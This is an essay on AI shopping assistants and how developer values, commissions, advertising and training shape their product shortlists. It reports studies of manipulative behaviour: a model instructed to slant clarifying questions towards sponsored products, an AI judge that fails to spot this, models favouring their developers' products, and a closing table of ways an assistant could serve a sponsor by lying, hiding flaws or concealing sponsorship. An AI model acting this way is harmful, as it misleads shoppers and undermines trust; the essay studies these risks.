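# When an AI system decides what a shopper sees: developer values, user autonomy, transparency and consent

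## What it means for an AI system to curate a purchase

A shopping assistant is a conversational program that helps people shop online. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that learned from a large amount of text how to write replies. It can also use other software to search, filter and rank a store's products, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The user types a request in ordinary words and gets a short written answer, usually listing several products with a reason or two for each.

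*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports how two AI systems answered a question about which phone has the best camera. AI Overviews, the summaries Google places on many of its search pages, named the Oppo Find X9 Ultra as the phone widely rated best. OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT named the iPhone 17 Pro Max and called it "my pick right now". The researchers put 117 real product questions to ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Google's assistant Gemini, three times each. Of the ChatGPT answers that recommended anything, 79% stated a favourite in the first person, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

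Curation is selecting, ordering and describing the options or evidence that a person will see. It produces a shortlist, the few options the system presents out of all those it could have presented. The user is the person who asks the question. The developer is the company that trains the AI model and sets its general behaviour. An operator is a business that builds a product on the model and gives the model standing instructions, such as a travel agency that puts a booking assistant on its website. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT.

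A user can also let the system choose the product as well as search for it. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) classifies shopping systems by who selects the product. Under assistance, the AI makes a shortlist and the user chooses from it. Under delegation, an AI agent selects one product and the user only approves the purchase. More broadly, delegation covers any arrangement in which the system chooses or buys instead of advising. A single service can offer both assistance and delegation.

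### Shelves, search pages and answers

Shops curated what customers saw long before computers did. Guo and colleagues describe how the kitchenware retailer Williams-Sonoma added a larger, more expensive bread maker to its range and then sold more of the old one, although the old model's price and quality hadn't changed. The new model influenced shoppers, but they could see both machines and knew whose store they were in.

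A page of search results resembles what an assistant does, but it gives the user more to compare. *Consumer Choice on the Internet*, an essay from the early years of chat search by the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, says that a search engine returns a whole page of ranked results, so the user can consult several sources before deciding, while a chat tends to elevate one answer. Search results were not a neutral baseline, though. The same essay shows a results page on which sponsored content fills everything visible before scrolling, and it complains that publishers who never tested a product outrank those who did.

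"One answer" here means one text, which usually covers more than one product. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 71% of ChatGPT's answers that recommended products grouped them by category, and between 82% and 97% of answers, depending on the system, included a question for the user. On a search page, the engine supplies the list, and reviewers and manufacturers supply the case for each product, often against each other. An assistant supplies both the list of phones and the case for each, so no rival reviewer is there to expose a poor argument for the first phone.

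Omissions are also harder to notice. When the researchers sent their questions through OpenAI's API, the connection that software developers use, they could see both the pages the web search returned and the pages the final answer cited. On average, the search returned about 37 pages and the answer cited about three. Some of the uncited pages may still have influenced the answer, but the data don't show whether they did. A shopper can check a search engine's second page of results or another aisle in a store, but someone reading a written answer can't tell whether a missing phone was dropped at the last step or doesn't exist.

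Asking the same question again reveals some of the missing options. The researchers measured the agreement between two answers to the same question by dividing the number of products that appear in both by the number of distinct products across the two. The average was 0.42 for AI Overviews, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.18 for ChatGPT. These figures somewhat understate the agreement because the count treats two spellings of one phone's name as two phones. Even so, a person who asks ChatGPT once sees only one of the varied answers it could give, and nothing on the screen indicates this. The user can ask for other options, but the reply comes from the same system.

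### Three sources of developer values

Any system that presents three phones out of hundreds leaves out nearly all of them, so omission alone does not prove bias. The concern is developer values, meaning whatever the developer's interests, moral commitments or training choices add to the selection beyond what the user asked for. Value substitution occurs when the selection follows the developer's priorities and the user's own priorities would have led to a different one. Developer values can influence the selection without substitution if they favour the product the user would have wanted anyway.

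Commercial interest is the most familiar source of bias in an AI system's rankings. In Guo and colleagues' model, a retail platform earns a commission when a shopper buys a product it hosts and nothing when the shopper buys from an outside seller. An assistant that can reach outside sellers serves the shopper better but may cost the platform money. Guo and colleagues assume that the AI ranks honestly, but a real platform has a reason to favor the products it hosts. Advertising creates a related pressure. OpenAI now sells ads in ChatGPT in over 40 countries and states that they do not influence the answers.

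A moral commitment works differently from paid placement. A developer that objects to battery farming might train its assistant to list free-range eggs first whenever someone asks for eggs. Nobody pays for this placement, and the user did not mention animal welfare, but someone at the company made the decision and could defend it in public.

The last source is training that produces a preference nobody chose. Consumer Reports notes, for example, that language models learn from text across the internet, including reviews by people who never touched the product, and that when many sites copy the same unreliable review, its conclusion becomes more deeply ingrained in the model. An assistant could come to favour a brand of vacuum cleaner this way even if the developer took no money from the manufacturer and has no opinion about vacuum cleaners. Calling such a preference a value stretches the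 word slightly, but it belongs with the other two sources because it can have the same effect on the shortlist and because the developer is best placed to find it and train it out.

The three causes can be hard to tell apart from outside. ChatGPT's habit of naming a personal favourite might be a design decision, perhaps because a confident answer pleases users, or an unintended by-product of training. The audit measured the habit but could not trace its origin. The cause still matters because it determines whether one can reasonably ask a developer to give up a payment, justify a principle or look for a fault.

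### Autonomy, paternalism, manipulation and informed consent

Arguments about curation use four terms from moral philosophy and medical ethics. One is autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life, including what they buy, by their own values and judgement. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires beyond being left alone. A shopper who doesn't want to compare forty phones and asks for a shortlist of three still exercises autonomy, because they have decided how to spend their time.

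Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice or information for their own good, without their agreement. An assistant that silently drops the most expensive phone because the user seems short of money acts paternalistically. The placement of the free-range eggs is different because it is for the sake of the hens.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them something to weigh. Falsely claiming that only two phones remain in stock is a clear example. The boundary is less clear when every statement is true but the order of the options influences the choice. Because manipulation describes a means and paternalism describes a motive, an act can be both manipulative and paternalistic. For example, a seller might use a false stock warning to push a customer towards a safer car seat.

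Informed consent is agreement by a person who understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. In shopping, it would require the user to know that the AI system is selecting what they see, to know roughly on what basis, and to have a workable way to decline. Accepting terms of service without reading them meets a much weaker standard.

### How many people shop this way

OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. But Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey that 24% of American adults said they used chatbots daily and 51% said they didn't use them at all.

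Estimates of how much ChatGPT use concerns shopping differ by a factor of ten. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use, from 2025, put product and service recommendations at roughly 2% of conversations. In June 2026, Dave Dugan, who heads OpenAI's advertising sales, told reporters that around 20% of questions have direct commercial intent (AdExchanger, *OpenAI says we are clearly in the advertising business now*). Profound's *Commercial conversations in ChatGPT more than doubled in a year* reports that 19.2% of a sample of American conversations were commercial by the same month, and that active users had about one commercial conversation every two weeks.

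Some of the gap comes from growth, and much of it probably comes from different definitions. "Commercial intent" is a wider category than a request for a recommendation, and a company that sells advertising has reason to define it broadly. The lower figure is the safer one for requests like the phone-camera example, though it is more than a year old. Counting shoppers instead of conversations gives a much larger share. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* cites a finding that 47% of online shoppers used AI in their most recent purchase, which could mean anything from asking one question to making a full comparison.

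More shoppers are reaching retailers through AI services. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American retail sites from links in AI services were up 91% from the previous year on Cyber Monday, the online sales day after Thanksgiving. These visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did, compared with 17% more often a year earlier. People who click through from an assistant may already be closer to buying, so the comparison does not show that the assistant persuaded them.

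By late 2026, AI shopping tools range from advising shoppers to buying for them. ChatGPT's shopping research writes buying guides based on the needs a user describes. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping recommends and compares products, and can also fill carts and make routine purchases automatically. The company's Buy for Me feature completes orders at other merchants' stores on request. Amazon's programme for outside sellers lists more than 100 million products, and tens of millions of them are eligible for Buy for Me. Muse, which Meta introduced in September 2026, researches products and buys them with the user's approval.

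Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) tracks orders that AI agents place themselves, a narrower measure than clicks, across the merchants whose orders the company screens for fraud. During the week of Thanksgiving 2026, Muse placed 53% of these orders, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Over the holiday weekend, agent orders were at 197 times the level of the previous year's peak season and averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Forter doesn't publish the number of orders, and a multiple that large usually means there were very few the year before.

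### Helper or decider

The central questions are whether this kind of selection replaces the user's values with the developer's, and which ethical standards should govern it. The answers depend largely on how much the selection determines what people buy, and the best available evidence on this can seem contradictory.

In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work at the company Scrunch AI, followed members of a consumer panel who had agreed to share their conversations with AI assistants and their browsing. They looked at answers that named a specific product at one of twenty large retailers, where the assistant had brought up the store and the person had not visited it in the past week. About 5% of these answers led the person to open any product page at that store within a day, and about 2% led to the page of the product the assistant had named.

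The influence looks slight across the 100 answers. Nearly everyone did something other than go to the store, at least within a day and at those stores. Those who did go kept browsing there, and they looked at two or more products slightly more often than on their other visits. They also ran about as many web searches that day as usual. This fits the view that the assistant only helps by making suggestions, which an adult with a search engine can accept or ignore.

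Among shoppers who went to look, 44% of the days with a product-page visit included a view of a product from the shopper's own answer. When the researchers substituted an answer given to somebody else about the same store and the same kind of product, the match fell to 1.5%. Shoppers had themselves mentioned only 8% of the matched products earlier in the conversation. After an answer that recommended products, 89% of visits carried no trace of the assistant's link, so click counts like Adobe's miss most of the effect.

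The study is observational and records visits, not purchases. Some shoppers may have already planned to visit the product's page before they asked the assistant. To settle whether an assistant's naming a product leads people to visit it, Iannelli and Ai suggest randomising which of several suitable products the assistant names and then tracking where people go.

An AI system can also influence a purchase before it shows any product. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as able to help people frame a decision and establish criteria for it. A user who starts out wanting "a good phone" may adopt camera quality as a criterion during the conversation, then judge the shortlist by it. Helping users form criteria may be the most useful thing an adviser does, but it also makes it harder to identify the user's own priorities and to notice if the system has substituted others.

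An honest ranking doesn't guarantee a good purchase either. Guo and colleagues assume an assistant that knows exactly what each shopper values and always presents the two best products. They also assume that shoppers give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out in the pair before them. Under these assumptions, some shoppers do worse than they would with no AI. In an invented example, a shopper values phone A at $500 and phone C at $200. The store sells A for $300 and C for $150, and the shopper buys A, for a gain of $200. An assistant then finds phone B, which is worth $420 to this shopper and sells for $230, while competition lowers the price of A to $290. The assistant correctly ranks A first and B second. But A is only a little better than B and still costs $60 more, so the price difference stands out, and the shopper buys B for a gain of $190. Showing B beside A changed what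 this person bought, even though no developer value entered the ranking. Shoppers as a group can still come out ahead in the model.

Delegating the purchase removes that error, because the agent picks A outright. It also removes the browsing that the panel study observed. A shopper who approves an agent's purchase without opening the store has seen only one phone and the agent's account of it.

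## How a shortlist is made, and where a developer's choices enter

An assistant goes through roughly the same stages whether it lists three phones or buys one. It interprets the request, sometimes asks a question, collects sources and product data, ranks the candidates and writes the answer. The developer makes decisions at every stage, and the user sees only some of the results. These stages are a simplification, because a single language model may handle several at once and companies publish little about how they divide the work.

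Suppose a user asks for a warm jacket that isn't too expensive, and three jackets are for sale. Each has scores from 0 to 10, and a higher price score means a cheaper jacket.

| Jacket | Low price | Warmth | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Synthetic | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Wool | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The user cares equally about price and warmth and hasn't mentioned animal welfare. The average of the price and warmth scores is 8.5 for down, 6.5 for synthetic and 5.5 for wool. If the answer has room for two jackets, an assistant that follows this user's priorities lists down first and synthetic second.

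### Interpreting the request

The user didn't say that the criteria matter equally, so the system has to infer how much weight to give each one. The developer influences that inference through training and by deciding what else the system may consult. Down has the best score on both of the user's criteria, so it ranks first however they are weighted. Wool overtakes synthetic for second place once warmth gets more than three quarters of the weight. A system that gives little weight to "not too expensive" can therefore produce a different shortlist, even if nobody gains from selling wool.

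OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says that when ChatGPT picks products, it considers the request together with the user's saved memories and custom instructions. It focuses more on price if the user names a budget of $30, and may focus on something else if they don't mention price. In OpenAI's example, a user who has said they dislike clowns asks for a goofy dog costume. ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes, which OpenAI acknowledges could be a mistake because the user might have been open to one. The user can ask for a correction, but only if they notice the omission, and a list of other costumes gives them little reason to suspect one.

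### Asking a clarifying question

An assistant can also ask users what they want instead of guessing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Shopping Research Assistant In ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT's shopping research partly on its "smart clarifying questions". Users see the questions but not why the system asked about some product features and not others.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether the question an AI system asks a shopper can, by itself, change the recommendation. Li created pairs of products, designated one product in each pair as sponsored and gave each simulated user fixed, private preferences. One AI model asked the user to compare two features. The user answered truthfully, and a second model then picked a product. The second model saw the products, the question and the answer but had no information about the sponsor.

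In 40 test cases, the second model picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. Li then told the questioning model that the platform benefits from the sponsored product, but asked it to remain helpful. This changed none of the second model's choices. When Li told the questioning model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the sponsored product's share rose to 70%. Compared with the neutral question, the slanted one led to a worse choice for the simulated user in 12 cases and a better choice in none.

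Li uses headphones to illustrate the problem. The assistant asks whether wearing comfort or battery life matters more. One user cares mostly about comfort. Another cares mostly about a feature the question leaves out, but would still put comfort ahead of battery life. Both truthfully answer "wearing comfort", and both get the more comfortable headphones. The two conversations are identical, but the choice is right only for the first user.

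The same thing can happen with the jackets. Suppose the developer wants wool on the shortlist, and the assistant asks whether warmth or animal welfare matters more. The user truthfully answers warmth. On warmth alone, down scores 9, wool 8 and synthetic 7, so synthetic drops off the list. The ranking follows the user's answer, but the assistant didn't ask about price, where wool has its worst score.

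Li's test used synthetic users with invented payoffs, and the harmful questions came from an explicit instruction to slant them, so it doesn't show that any company does this or that real shoppers would be worse off. But it illustrates how inspecting the final recommendation can miss the influence. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with the visible evidence, although five were appreciably worse for the user than the best option. When the judge assessed the questions, it marked all 20 conversations as failing to cover the real trade-off.

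### Finding sources and products

An assistant can rank only the products it finds. It gets them from what the model learned in training, from web pages and from data that merchants supply, and the developer controls its access to each of these sources.

Training matters even when the assistant can search the web. OpenAI says that ChatGPT considers, among other things, the responses it generates before it looks at any new search results. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked six models to recommend brands in five product categories and compared the answers with an independent list of competitors. When the request named only a category, the models left out many established brands, and there was little evidence that they gave more popular brands more prominence. A shopper who doesn't see a familiar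 brand may assume that the assistant rejected it, when the model may never have generated it as an option.

Licensing deals affect which web pages an assistant can draw on. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit, and that OpenAI's deal with the publisher Axel Springer makes articles from Politico and Business Insider available in ChatGPT. Their September 2026 audit also compared the websites that the answers displayed as sources. As with recommended products, they divided the number of shared items by the number of distinct ones, a measure called the Jaccard overlap:

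J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two answers each cite three websites and have one in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%.

When asked the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini displayed websites that overlapped by 5.4% on average, and in 76.7% of comparisons they had none in common. Chance explains part of the difference, since two ChatGPT answers to the same question overlapped by only 26%. Low overlap doesn't mean either system chose bad sources, because many websites review phones and each answer typically displayed about three. But a person who picks one assistant over another is also unknowingly picking a different set of reviewers.

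Merchants increasingly supply product data themselves through feeds, which are structured lists of their products. According to OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*, Target, Sephora, Best Buy and other large retailers have connected their catalogues. OpenAI accepts direct feeds only from approved partners, according to its developer documentation, but ChatGPT already receives product data from merchants that use Shopify, a service for running online stores.

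Profound's *ChatGPT 5.6 has transformed Shopping mode* reports that the share of ChatGPT's shopping mode recommendations supplied by feeds rose from 8.26% on 9 July 2026 to 61.54% on 10 July. OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July. Around the same time, 450 of Profound's customers lost at least a third of their visibility in ChatGPT's shopping results, and 67 gained at least a third. Profound sells services to brands that want to appear in AI answers, so it benefits when merchants worry about feeds, and its explanation for the jump is based on the timing. Still, such a large jump in one day probably came from a change at OpenAI, since merchants are unlikely to have all changed their data at once.

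The same release also appears to have changed which web pages ChatGPT retrieves. Peec AI, which also tracks how brands appear in AI answers, found that articles listing the best products in a category fell from 15.47% to 8.19% of the pages retrieved for purchase requests. Product pages became the largest group at 16.39%, and nearly all of them belonged to the brand or manufacturer. In the audit, 56.7% of the websites that ChatGPT displayed were automatically classified as editorial or review sites. The two sets of figures don't conflict, because one covers retrieved pages and the other displayed websites, but a user who judges an answer by its visible sources may underestimate how much of the material came from sellers.

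If the assistant relies on feeds and the shop selling the down jacket doesn't have one, that jacket never gets a score. The assistant then lists the synthetic and wool jackets, correctly ranked at 6.5 and 5.5. The best jacket for this user is missing, although the ranking itself has no bias.

Outsiders struggle to check this stage. Researchers often work through an API because it gives them more control and sometimes reveals more than the website. But when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to each system's website and API moments apart, the two shared on average only 12.0% of their source domains for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. They also found a wide gap between the pages ChatGPT retrieved and the pages it cited, but they measured it through the API, and the website may behave differently.

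### Ranking the candidates

A developer's priorities can enter the ranking as an extra term in each product's score. Suppose the developer objects to cruelty in farming and adds each jacket's animal welfare score, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda):

- Down: 8.5 + 2λ
- Synthetic: 6.5 + 9λ
- Wool: 5.5 + 5λ

Synthetic starts 2 points behind down and gains 7λ on it, so it takes first place once λ exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Price and warmth each have a weight of 0.5, so welfare can change the winner with little more than half the weight of price. Down then stays on the shortlist in second place until λ exceeds 1, when wool replaces it and the user no longer sees the jacket that suits them best.

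If the welfare term is removed and the developer earns a commission on wool alone, wool's score becomes 5.5 + 10μ, where μ (mu) is the weight on the commission, and the other scores stay the same. Wool overtakes synthetic when μ exceeds 0.1 and overtakes down when μ exceeds 0.3. Between those values, down still comes first, so a user who checks only the top recommendation won't notice that the commission has moved wool onto the shortlist in place of the cheaper synthetic jacket.

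The user sees the order of the products but not the scores behind it. A shortlist of down and wool could come from a commission, a slanted question about warmth, or an honest reading of the request that gave warmth most of the weight. To tell such causes apart, researchers run experiments on sponsored recommendations and how AI travel agents weigh animal welfare.

Companies' own descriptions help only a little. OpenAI discloses that its safety standards and product policies are among the factors in product selection, but users don't learn which products these rules removed from a particular list. In late October 2026, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* also stated that ChatGPT selects products independently and that OpenAI's partnerships don't influence the results. By early December, that assurance was gone from the page, though the page still stated that product results are not ads.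 The removal doesn't prove that partnerships now affect the ranking. ChatGPT also ranks merchants, and the price it shows first usually comes from the first merchant on the list. OpenAI warns that this may not be the lowest price available.

Researchers can estimate the weights in a ranking from outside by changing the products and watching what the system picks. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built ACES, a mock online store in which AI agents shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had instructions to buy something that would suit a typical person. The researchers shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They then fitted an equation that resembles the jacket scores. Each product j has a utility Uⱼ, which adds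 up its features multiplied by their weights, and the agent picks it with probability

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. A higher utility makes a product more likely to win without guaranteeing it.

Position had large effects, which differed between models. Among eight otherwise identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a given product 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often if it was in the second or third column of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the third and fourth. Strong position effects remained when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so the visual layout can't be the whole explanation.

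If GPT-4.1 would otherwise pick a product 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" label lowered that to 8.0% and an "Overall Pick" label raised it to 19.9%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, "Overall Pick" raised it from 10% to 42.6%. The penalty for sponsorship is only partly reassuring, because it applies when the agent can see that someone paid, and an advertiser may still gain overall if the payment also buys a place in the top row.

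Instructions changed some of these weights but not others. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the agents became far more sensitive to price, and the advantage of "Overall Pick" nearly disappeared. But telling Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to ignore position did not significantly change their position preferences. A user can therefore override a platform's endorsement by stating a priority, but can't reliably use instructions to stop an agent from favouring the top row.

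A developer's update can also shift sales between products overnight. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent went from slightly preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row. The toilet paper it chose most often changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, although the products and their descriptions stayed the same. Newer models have since replaced all of these. On a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same general pattern with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which are also no longer the latest models.

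Sellers can take advantage of a model's weights. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description in each category without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a mouse pad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured how large a price premium individual sales phrases could offset. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models, using headphones and coffee machines. For GPT-4o, a best-seller claim citing over 10,000 customers offset a premium of about 13%, or roughly $17 on a $130 item. A recommendation by audio experts offset about 20% on headphones but only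 about 2% on coffee machines, so its effect on GPT-4o's choices depended on whether the expertise was relevant.

The phrase "Only a few left in stock" offset a price difference of just 1.6%, even though GPT-4o chose the product with that phrase 95% of the time when prices were equal. A test at equal prices would have made the phrase look almost as powerful as the best-seller claim. The expert recommendation offset a price difference of 14.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet, partly because models differ in how strongly they react to price.

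Giving weight to such phrases isn't always a mistake. Buecheler and colleagues stipulated that every claim was true, and a real expert recommendation gives a buyer some information. The choice was also artificial, with only two products and no reviews. But a shopper who asks for "good headphones" can't tell that a sentence in the listing outweighed a $17 price difference. They could check the answer if they had asked for the cheaper of two similar pairs.

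### Writing the answer

The developer also influences how the answer presents the shortlist. An assistant could write "My pick is the down jacket" or "Down is cheaper and warmer, and synthetic is kinder to animals". The second version brings animal welfare into the decision without changing the order of the products, and the user can see the consideration and dismiss it.

In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers were much closer to the first version. ChatGPT named a personal favourite far more often than the other two systems, and it called some product the best in 73% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. Depending on the system, though, 27% to 40% of questions got an answer with a "best" product on some attempts but not on others.

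The researchers collected these answers in the Netherlands without logging in, so a regular user with saved memories may see something different. They also excluded very specific requests. The figures for AI Overviews come from only 134 of 351 searches, because on the others no overview appeared or the researchers couldn't recover its text.

ChatGPT writes product labels too. OpenAI explains that "Budget-friendly" might mean reviewers often mention good value, and doesn't necessarily mark the lowest price. The synthetic jacket could carry that label next to a cheaper down jacket. This stage is the easiest to check because users can see every word, but they would still need the prices and reviews behind a label to know whether it is misleading.

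### Preferences that nobody chose

Presumably no one at Anthropic wanted Claude Sonnet 4 to favour the middle columns of a web page. But the preference could cost sellers money and leave buyers with a worse product, so it matters whether it counts as a developer value.

There is a good case that an unintended leaning in a model is not a developer value. A value is something that a person or company holds and could defend, and nobody holds this leaning. Calling it a value suggests that someone intended it, and encourages people to debate it as a principle when it should be fixed as a fault. The term could also become useless, because training leaves a model with countless small leanings, and counting them all as developer values would make the term cover nearly everything the model does.

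The argument that it does count starts with the effect on the user. If training left a model with a bias toward wool worth slightly more than one point, synthetic would drop off the jacket shortlist just as it does when the developer earns a commission. The developer chose the training methods, decided what to test and released the model. Once someone has documented the bias, keeping it is also a decision, though removing it can be hard, as the failed instruction to ignore position shows.

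Preferences that benefit the developer are more troubling. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked seven models for recommendations in 161 categories, using six versions of each request. When asked about coding agents, Anthropic's models tended to recommend Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenAI's tended to recommend OpenAI's Codex, though there were exceptions, including GPT models that recommended Claude. A developer could have trained this favouritism in deliberately, or it could have come from training text that contained a lot of the company's own material. It's impossible to tell which from the recommendations alone. The recommendations also changed considerably between successive models from the same company, which would be odd if each company had a settled policy on every category.

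The broader view is more useful for judging a shortlist. Blame is a separate matter that depends on what the developer knew or could reasonably have found out. A company that has never noticed its model's tendency to favour wool has a fault to look for. But if it finds the model favouring the company's own products and doesn't correct this when it could, it has adopted that preference.

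## When the developer is paid for the recommendation

An AI company can earn money from a shopping question by selling advertising space beside an independent answer, or by letting a payment influence the answer itself. In the example of the three jackets, the first arrangement might place an ad for the wool jacket below a shortlist of the down and synthetic ones. The second is what happened when the commission put the wool jacket on the shortlist. Wool is a sponsored option in both cases, meaning that its sale or display earns the developer or operator money, but only the second arrangement changes the advice.

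### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription. Subscribers to the more expensive plans saw no ads, and Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

OpenAI promised to label ads, keep them visually separate from ChatGPT's answers and prevent them from influencing those answers. It also said advertisers would receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. It chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads, so someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. The promised independence therefore did not stop conversations from influencing which ads people saw.

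At launch, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) explains that OpenAI's documentation for advertisers describes an auction in which bids also count. In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a coat shop bids $2.00 a click with a relevance of 0.5, and a ski shop bids $1.50 with a relevance of 0.8. The ski shop wins by 1.2 to 1.0 and pays $1.25 a click.

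By the end of August, ChatGPT ads were running in just over 40 countries and bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. They had expanded to 89 countries by 21 October, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

At launch, OpenAI kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. Accepting these ads doesn't by itself break the original promise, which restricted the conversations where ads could appear rather than the companies that could advertise.

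OpenAI also promised safeguards against narrow targeting. In October the news site 404 Media bought ads to test the system and found that advertisers could upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers to reach particular ChatGPT users. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that a list must match at least 25,000 users before advertisers can target it, and that they can't see who matched.

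### Who sees the ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran the most detailed outside test. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial makeups. More than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT produced 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, and most promoted a company rather than a particular product.

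Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. The odds of receiving one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so they would be about a third lower for an account from a neighbourhood $20,000 richer. The researchers couldn't tell why. Advertisers might have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated conversations might have differed in ways that attracted ads. They found no significant link between race and receiving ads, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

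Estimates of how often ChatGPT shows ads depend on which questions the testers ask. The search-advertising firm Adthena found ads on 4.47% of American queries (Rijo, 2026, *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries*). Retail accounted for 39% of the ads but 24% of the queries, which implies a rate of about 7% for retail queries. The marketing company SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial ones (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). Another count found ads in 47% of conversations about video games (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*). Shoppers evidently see more ads than other users, but the figures vary too much to give a reliable rate.

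Floodlight, an advertising company, ran 550 product queries and found that the brand ChatGPT recommended was almost never the one advertising (Star-Telegram, *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising*). This fits OpenAI's promise and would be surprising if advertisers could buy a recommendation. But 84% of the queries produced no ad at all, and the count can't detect a small advantage for advertisers. A better test would run the same queries before and after a brand starts advertising, and compare the change in how often ChatGPT recommends it with the change for similar brands that don't advertise.

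### Developers that decline to sell ads

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, keeping its assistant Claude free of ads and describing it as a "space to think", according to *ChatGPT Begins Testing Ads While Keeping Answers Independent and Conversations Private*. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google sells ads above and below AI Overviews, and in some countries inside them, but said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. That statement does little to commit Google to keeping the app free of ads.

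A developer that refuses ads still has other commercial interests. A developer funded by subscriptions, for example, gains when its model recommends the developer's own products. Operators can also add their own incentives. A travel agency that earns commission from certain airlines could tell its booking assistant to favour them, whether or not the model's developer sells advertising.

### An incentive inside the answer

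Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models behave when an operator gives them such an instruction. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, whose four maxims are to say only what you have good reason to believe, give as much information as the other person needs and no more, be relevant, and be brief and clear. They also drew on American advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the commission that enforces it has objected to rankings that look objective but secretly depend on payment. From these sources they derived seven situations in which a user's interests conflict with a company's.

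| Situation | What would serve the company |
|---|---|
| Two products are equally good, but the sponsored one costs more | Recommending the expensive one |
| The user asks to buy from a company that isn't a sponsor | Interrupting with a sponsor's product |
| The user is comparing a sponsored product with a rival | Flattering or lying about the sponsored one |
| Knowing about the sponsorship might put the user off | Keeping quiet about it |
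| The sponsored product has a flaw | Leaving out the flaw |
| The AI system can do the task itself | Sending the user to a paid service |
| A sponsored service would probably harm the user | Recommending it anyway |

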